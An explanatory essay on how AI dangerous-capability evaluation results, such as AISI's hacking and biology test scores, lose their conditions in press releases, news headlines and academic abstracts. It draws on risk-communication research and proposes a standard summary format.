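Most people learn about a dangerous-capability evaluation from a press release, a news story or just a headline, rather than the evaluator's report. These shorter versions usually omit most of the conditions that the reported figure depends on. AISI's finding that AI models could complete half of a set of apprentice-level hacking tasks is a useful example because AISI and the UK government published several versions of it in December 2025.

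### The 50% figure on its way to the news

The table compares five versions, starting with the main text of AISI's Trends Report.

| Version | Success rate | Starting point | Whose scores | Meaning of "apprentice" | Warning about real-world use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trends Report, main text and appendix | 50% on average | under 9%, late 2023 | the best models | 1–3 years' experience | yes |
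| Trends Report, executive summary | 50% on average | just over 10%, early 2024 | AI models | under 1 year's experience | not for this figure |
| AISI's short online summary | 50% | 9%, late 2023 | models | not given | not for this figure |
| Government press release | around 50% | under 9%, 2023 | the most advanced systems | not given | yes |
| Government factsheet | not given | not given | – | – | – |

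The change of starting point hardly matters, because the two dates are only a few months apart and the gain is about 40 percentage points from either. Dropping "best" matters more, because AISI's chart shows the highest score so far, and a typical model would have done worse. Both meanings of "apprentice" come from the Trends Report. Its glossary already had the definition that AISI used in July 2026, so the report itself is inconsistent, and the discrepancy isn't due to a later change of policy. None of the versions gives the number of apprentice tasks or the token budget.

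The UK government included an important warning in its press release that these were "controlled tests, not real-world use". But it also misstated the experience that AISI's expert tasks typically require, changing "more than 10+ years" to "up to 10 years", which is closer to AISI's practitioner level.

The biology results changed more in the press release. AISI had reported that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with an AI model's help, without giving a success rate for novices who had no AI. The press release said AI was helping non-experts with lab work "that would previously have been out of reach". AISI's published evidence didn't establish that non-experts couldn't do this work without AI.

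In a factsheet published the same day, the UK government promises a picture of what AI systems "can and cannot currently do" but gives no test scores.

News coverage varied. The technology site DIGIT repeated the government's cyber findings almost word for word, including "up to 10 years". Vallance, in *One in three using AI for emotional support and conversation, UK says*, left out the 50% but reported the experts' experience correctly. He also wrote that AI's ability to find and exploit security flaws was in some cases "doubling every eight months", whereas AISI had measured the length of the tasks that models could complete. His headline leaves out the time period. A third of people in AISI's survey had used AI for emotional support or social interaction at some point in the past year, while 8% did so weekly.

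So most of the conditions disappeared before any journalist was involved. Health research has the same problem. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 university press releases with the resulting news. When a press release overstated what an animal study meant for humans, 86% of the news stories did too, compared with 10% when it didn't. The study was observational, so it can't prove that the press releases caused the exaggeration.

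Journalists do drop conditions themselves. Blockport's headline *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs* leaves out that the 73% is for expert-level tasks, although the article includes this. A reader would probably take 73% as the score on capture-the-flag tasks in general, which makes the model look less capable than it was, because it did better on easier tasks. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* described AISI's 4.7-month doubling time as "doubling results in one benchmark", but the estimated length of the tasks had doubled, not the success rate.

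### Academic abstracts that generalise to "AI"

Abstracts of academic papers often leave out conditions given in the methods section. In *Frontier Lag* (May 2026, revised September), Gringras and Salahshoor measured how often this happens. They searched an academic database for papers about language models from January 2022 to April 2026 and got 112,303 results. An AI model then read the titles and abstracts and kept 18,574 papers that had tested named models on tasks in areas such as medicine, law and coding. It also judged whether each abstract's conclusion was about the models tested or about AI as a whole.

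About 52.5% of the abstracts generalised to AI as a whole, with a 95% interval of 47% to 58%. This estimate corrects for the AI model's errors, using 231 papers that both researchers coded by hand. The odds that an abstract generalised rose by 23% with each year of publication. When the share of abstracts that generalise is near 50%, that is an increase of about five percentage points a year.

The abstracts rarely described the test conditions. Of 1,044 abstracts about models that can reason step by step before answering, 23 (2.2%) stated whether this feature was on. Among papers on such models whose full text was available, 21.2% stated this. Only 18.4% of the full texts gave the date of testing.

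The tested models were also often out of date. The median paper's best model was 10.45 points behind the leading model on Epoch AI's capability index. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 scores about eight points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The 10.45-point figure is uncertain because Gringras and Salahshoor had to assume for most papers that testing took place 180 days before publication. In the 746 papers that gave a testing date and tested a model with a known score, the median gap was only 3.52 points.

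Generalising from an old model with its features switched off usually makes AI look weaker than it is, whereas many headlines about hacking tests make it look more dangerous. Both errors come from leaving out a condition of the test. The audit doesn't show that any particular abstract was wrong, since nobody repeated the tests with newer models. It also covers ordinary academic research, not dangerous-capability evaluations, so it can't show how often evaluators such as AISI make the same mistake.

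The audit's own percentages also depend on the denominator. It found 790 papers with all three of the problems it looked for: an outdated model, missing test settings, and a general claim about AI with no human comparison. That is 8.9% of the papers where the researchers expected a human comparison, or 4.4% of nearly the whole collection.

### How people read risk figures

Psychologists and medical researchers have spent decades testing how people understand numbers like these. One finding, known as denominator neglect, is that people pay too much attention to the number of cases and too little to the total. In *When a 12.86% Mortality is More Dangerous than 24.14%* (1997), Yamagishi found that students rated cancer as riskier when told it kills 1,286 people out of 10,000 than when told it kills 24.14 out of 100, even though the second risk is almost twice as high. "Thousands of vulnerabilities",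 with no total given, is likely to have a similar effect.

The format of a risk estimate affects professionals' decisions too. In *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000) asked forensic psychologists and psychiatrists whether to discharge a patient. When the risk of violence was given as a percentage, 21% refused, compared with 41% when it was given as the same number of patients out of 100, perhaps because the count made them picture actual violent patients. Counts are therefore not neutral, even when they are easier to understand.

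Natural frequencies, which are counts that all start from the same group of cases, are usually easier to understand than probabilities. For example, of every 100 of Claude Mythos Preview's serious-looking findings that reviewers checked, about 91 were real problems, and 62 were both real and as serious as the model had claimed. *Meta-Analysis of the Effect of Natural Frequencies on Bayesian Reasoning* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2017) combined 35 articles. People solved about 4% of problems that required them to combine several probabilities and 24% when the problems used natural frequencies, so most answers were still wrong even in the easier format.

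Relative figures, such as an uplift ratio reported without the two success rates, make effects seem bigger. The Cochrane review *Using alternative statistical formats for presenting risks and risk reductions* (Akl, Oxman and colleagues, 2011) covered 35 studies of patients, other members of the public and health professionals. People found a treatment more persuasive when they read the relative reduction in risk rather than the absolute one, by about two thirds of a standard deviation, although they understood the two formats about equally well.

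None of the studies in that review involved policymakers, but an older survey questioned people in a similar role. Fahey, Griffiths and Peters sent questionnaires to 182 members of English health authorities, who decided which services to pay for (*Evidence based purchasing*, 1995). The questionnaire presented the results of a screening programme and a rehabilitation programme in four ways each, as if each version described a different programme. Members were significantly more willing to fund a programme when they saw the relative reduction, and only three noticed that the four versions gave the same results.

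No published experiment appears to have tested how policymakers or other readers interpret dangerous-capability scores. The medical findings probably apply in part, since the arithmetic is the same. But most people have some idea of what a heart attack is, and few know what a capture-the-flag task is, so readers may have more trouble understanding the tasks than the percentages.

Standard formats have worked well in medicine. In *Using a Drug Facts Box to Communicate Drug Benefits and Harms* (2009), Schwartz, Woloshin and Welch tested a one-page table showing how people fared with and without a drug. In one trial of 231 people, 68% of those who saw the table chose the better of two heartburn drugs, compared with 31% of those who saw ordinary advertising material. In another trial of 219 people, 72% of those who saw the table correctly stated how much a statin reduced the risk, compared with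 9% of those who did not.

GRADE, a system for rating medical evidence, uses a similar table to summarise the findings of a review. *Summary-of-findings tables in Cochrane reviews improved understanding and rapid retrieval of key information* (Rosenbaum, Glenton and Oxman, 2010) reports a trial in which 33 people received a review with or without this table. On one question about the results, 93% of people with the table answered correctly, compared with 44% of those without it. People with the table also found the main results faster, in an average of 90 seconds instead of four minutes. The trial was small, however, and the public would probably do worse, because the participants were attending a meeting of the organisation that produces the reviews.

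### AISI's full sentence about a time horizon

AISI's May 2026 post gives a good example of how to word a result in the sentence that explains Claude Sonnet 4.5's 16-minute time horizon. That sentence includes the test setup, the token budget, the success rate and the kind of task in 42 words.

Each part of the wording prevents a misreading. Without "80% of the time", readers might think the model always succeeds at 16-minute tasks and always fails at longer ones. They might also think the 16-minute figure applies to breaking into a company if the summary didn't limit the type of task.

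Still, few non-experts would know whether 2.5 million tokens is a lot. AISI explains elsewhere in the post that this is a low limit. The sentence also includes no range of uncertainty, and it appears in the middle of the post, after an opening about how quickly the task length is doubling, which is the part ITPro reported.

A summary for general readers could read: "AISI's tests suggest that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed in about four out of five attempts at small hacking exercises that take a human expert 16 minutes. AISI let the model use only a small amount of computing power, so it might do better with more. Attacking a real company is a longer and different task."

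### A proposed format

The format below is this reference's own proposal. It borrows from AISI's sentence and from the medical tables, and nobody has tested it on readers.

| Item | What the summary should give |
|---|---|
| What was attempted | the task in ordinary words, and whether it was a simulation, a written test or physical work |
| Out of how many | successes and attempts, plus the number of different tasks |
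| How hard, and for whom | the experience or time that a person would need |
| Under which conditions | safeguards, defenders and budget, starting with whichever affects the result most |
| Compared with whom | the other group's or model's score, before any ratio |
| How uncertain | a range, and what the range leaves out |
| What it does not show | the most tempting wrong conclusion, including any reason why the true ability could be higher |

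The headline should contain the attempt, the count and the most important condition, because many people will read nothing else. The remaining items fit in a short paragraph. If the evaluator hasn't published an item, the summary should say so, since readers may otherwise assume it doesn't matter.

Here is the 73% that Blockport's headline gave as a share of all capture-the-flag tasks:

> Claude Mythos Preview succeeds in 73% of attempts at expert-level hacking exercises
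>
> The UK's AI Security Institute tested the model on exercises meant for people with at least ten years' experience. No model had completed one before April 2025, though earlier models may have had smaller computing budgets. The institute has not said how many exercises there were, so the margin of error is unclear. Each exercise tests a specific skill, and the score does not measure how often the model could complete a whole attack. The model might score higher with a larger computing budget.

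The second is the Zero Energy result, which Constantin summed up in a headline as having "blown through" the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours:

> With its safeguards off, GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated company network in all 12 attempts. This was the hardest network the AI Security Institute had built, and an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. Half of GPT-6.2 Astra's attempts took more than 15 hours. No security team was watching, and a setup error made the task easier. With only 12 attempts, the true success rate on this network could be as low as about 76%. The test does not show that someone using the public version could break into a real company. A larger budget or human help could make the model more capable than it was here.

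The third is the study whose researchers reported that AI made novices "4.16 times more accurate":

> Beginners solved about 17 in 100 hard biology problems with AI and 5 in 100 without it. The group without AI could search the internet. The true figure with AI could plausibly be from 12 to 27 in 100. The study had 57 participants and eight sets of written and computer-based problems. On one of the sets, virologists averaged 22%. The study does not show whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work, and a separate trial of laboratory work found no significant difference. People with more practice at using AI might gain more.

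AISI's odds ratio of 4.7 can't be rewritten in this format without the two missing success rates.

### Objections to the format

Many readers will stop at the headline without reading the rewritten paragraphs, which have roughly 80 to 100 words each. But even a short headline can include a denominator. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* includes the number of steps, successes and attempts, and is shorter than The Decoder's headline about the same model clearing "all cyberattack simulations". However, "AISI Hack" could suggest that the model had hacked AISI.

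Caveats further down do tend to get lost. In *Claims of causality in health news* (2019), Adams, Challenger and colleagues worked with British press offices to vary the wording of 312 press releases at random. Of the resulting news stories, 15% included a caveat about cause and effect when the researchers had tried to put one in the press release, compared with 10% when they hadn't, a difference that could be chance. But press offices didn't always use the assigned wording, and based on what they actually sent out, the figures were 20% and 0%. Press releases with caveats were no less likely to get news coverage, but four out of five of the resulting stories left the caveat out, which is a strong reason to put the most important condition in the headline.

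A more serious worry is that caveats could hide a real warning. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC wanted every organisation to reconsider its risks. A manager who reads about the missing security team, the disabled safeguards and the setup error might decide that no action is needed. That would be a bad response to models going from 0 to 12 successes on the same network. The proposed format therefore puts the result before the limits and includes reasons why the true ability could be higher. This may not be enough, because a list of limits can sound reassuring even if half of them suggest the true ability is higher. An agency issuing urgent advice should state the advice first and explain the test afterwards.

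Admitting uncertainty seems to damage trust less than officials might fear. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, ran five experiments with 5,780 people. A numerical range lowered trust in the figure and its source only slightly, while vague verbal statements lowered it more. "Between 12 and 27 in 100" is therefore probably better than "the result is uncertain".

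Evaluators could also game the format. A company could fill in every item truthfully after choosing easy tasks, a weak comparison group or the one result out of ten that suits it. It could list five trivial limits and leave out the one that matters. Disclosure standards can make some of this visible, but a summary can't repair a badly chosen test. It would help if evaluators let an outside reviewer choose the final item and drafted the summary before the test, with blanks for the numbers. Drafting it early would stop them from switching to a more flattering count afterwards, though they could still decide not to publish.

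Testing the format on readers would be cheap. Researchers could show each person either the original headline or the rewritten version, then ask what the model had done, how often it had succeeded, and whether the public version could do the same. If 30% of people understood the original, about 160 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 45% with the rewritten version. The researchers should also ask people who run computer networks what they would do next, because a version that they understand but don't act on would be a poor way to report a real danger.
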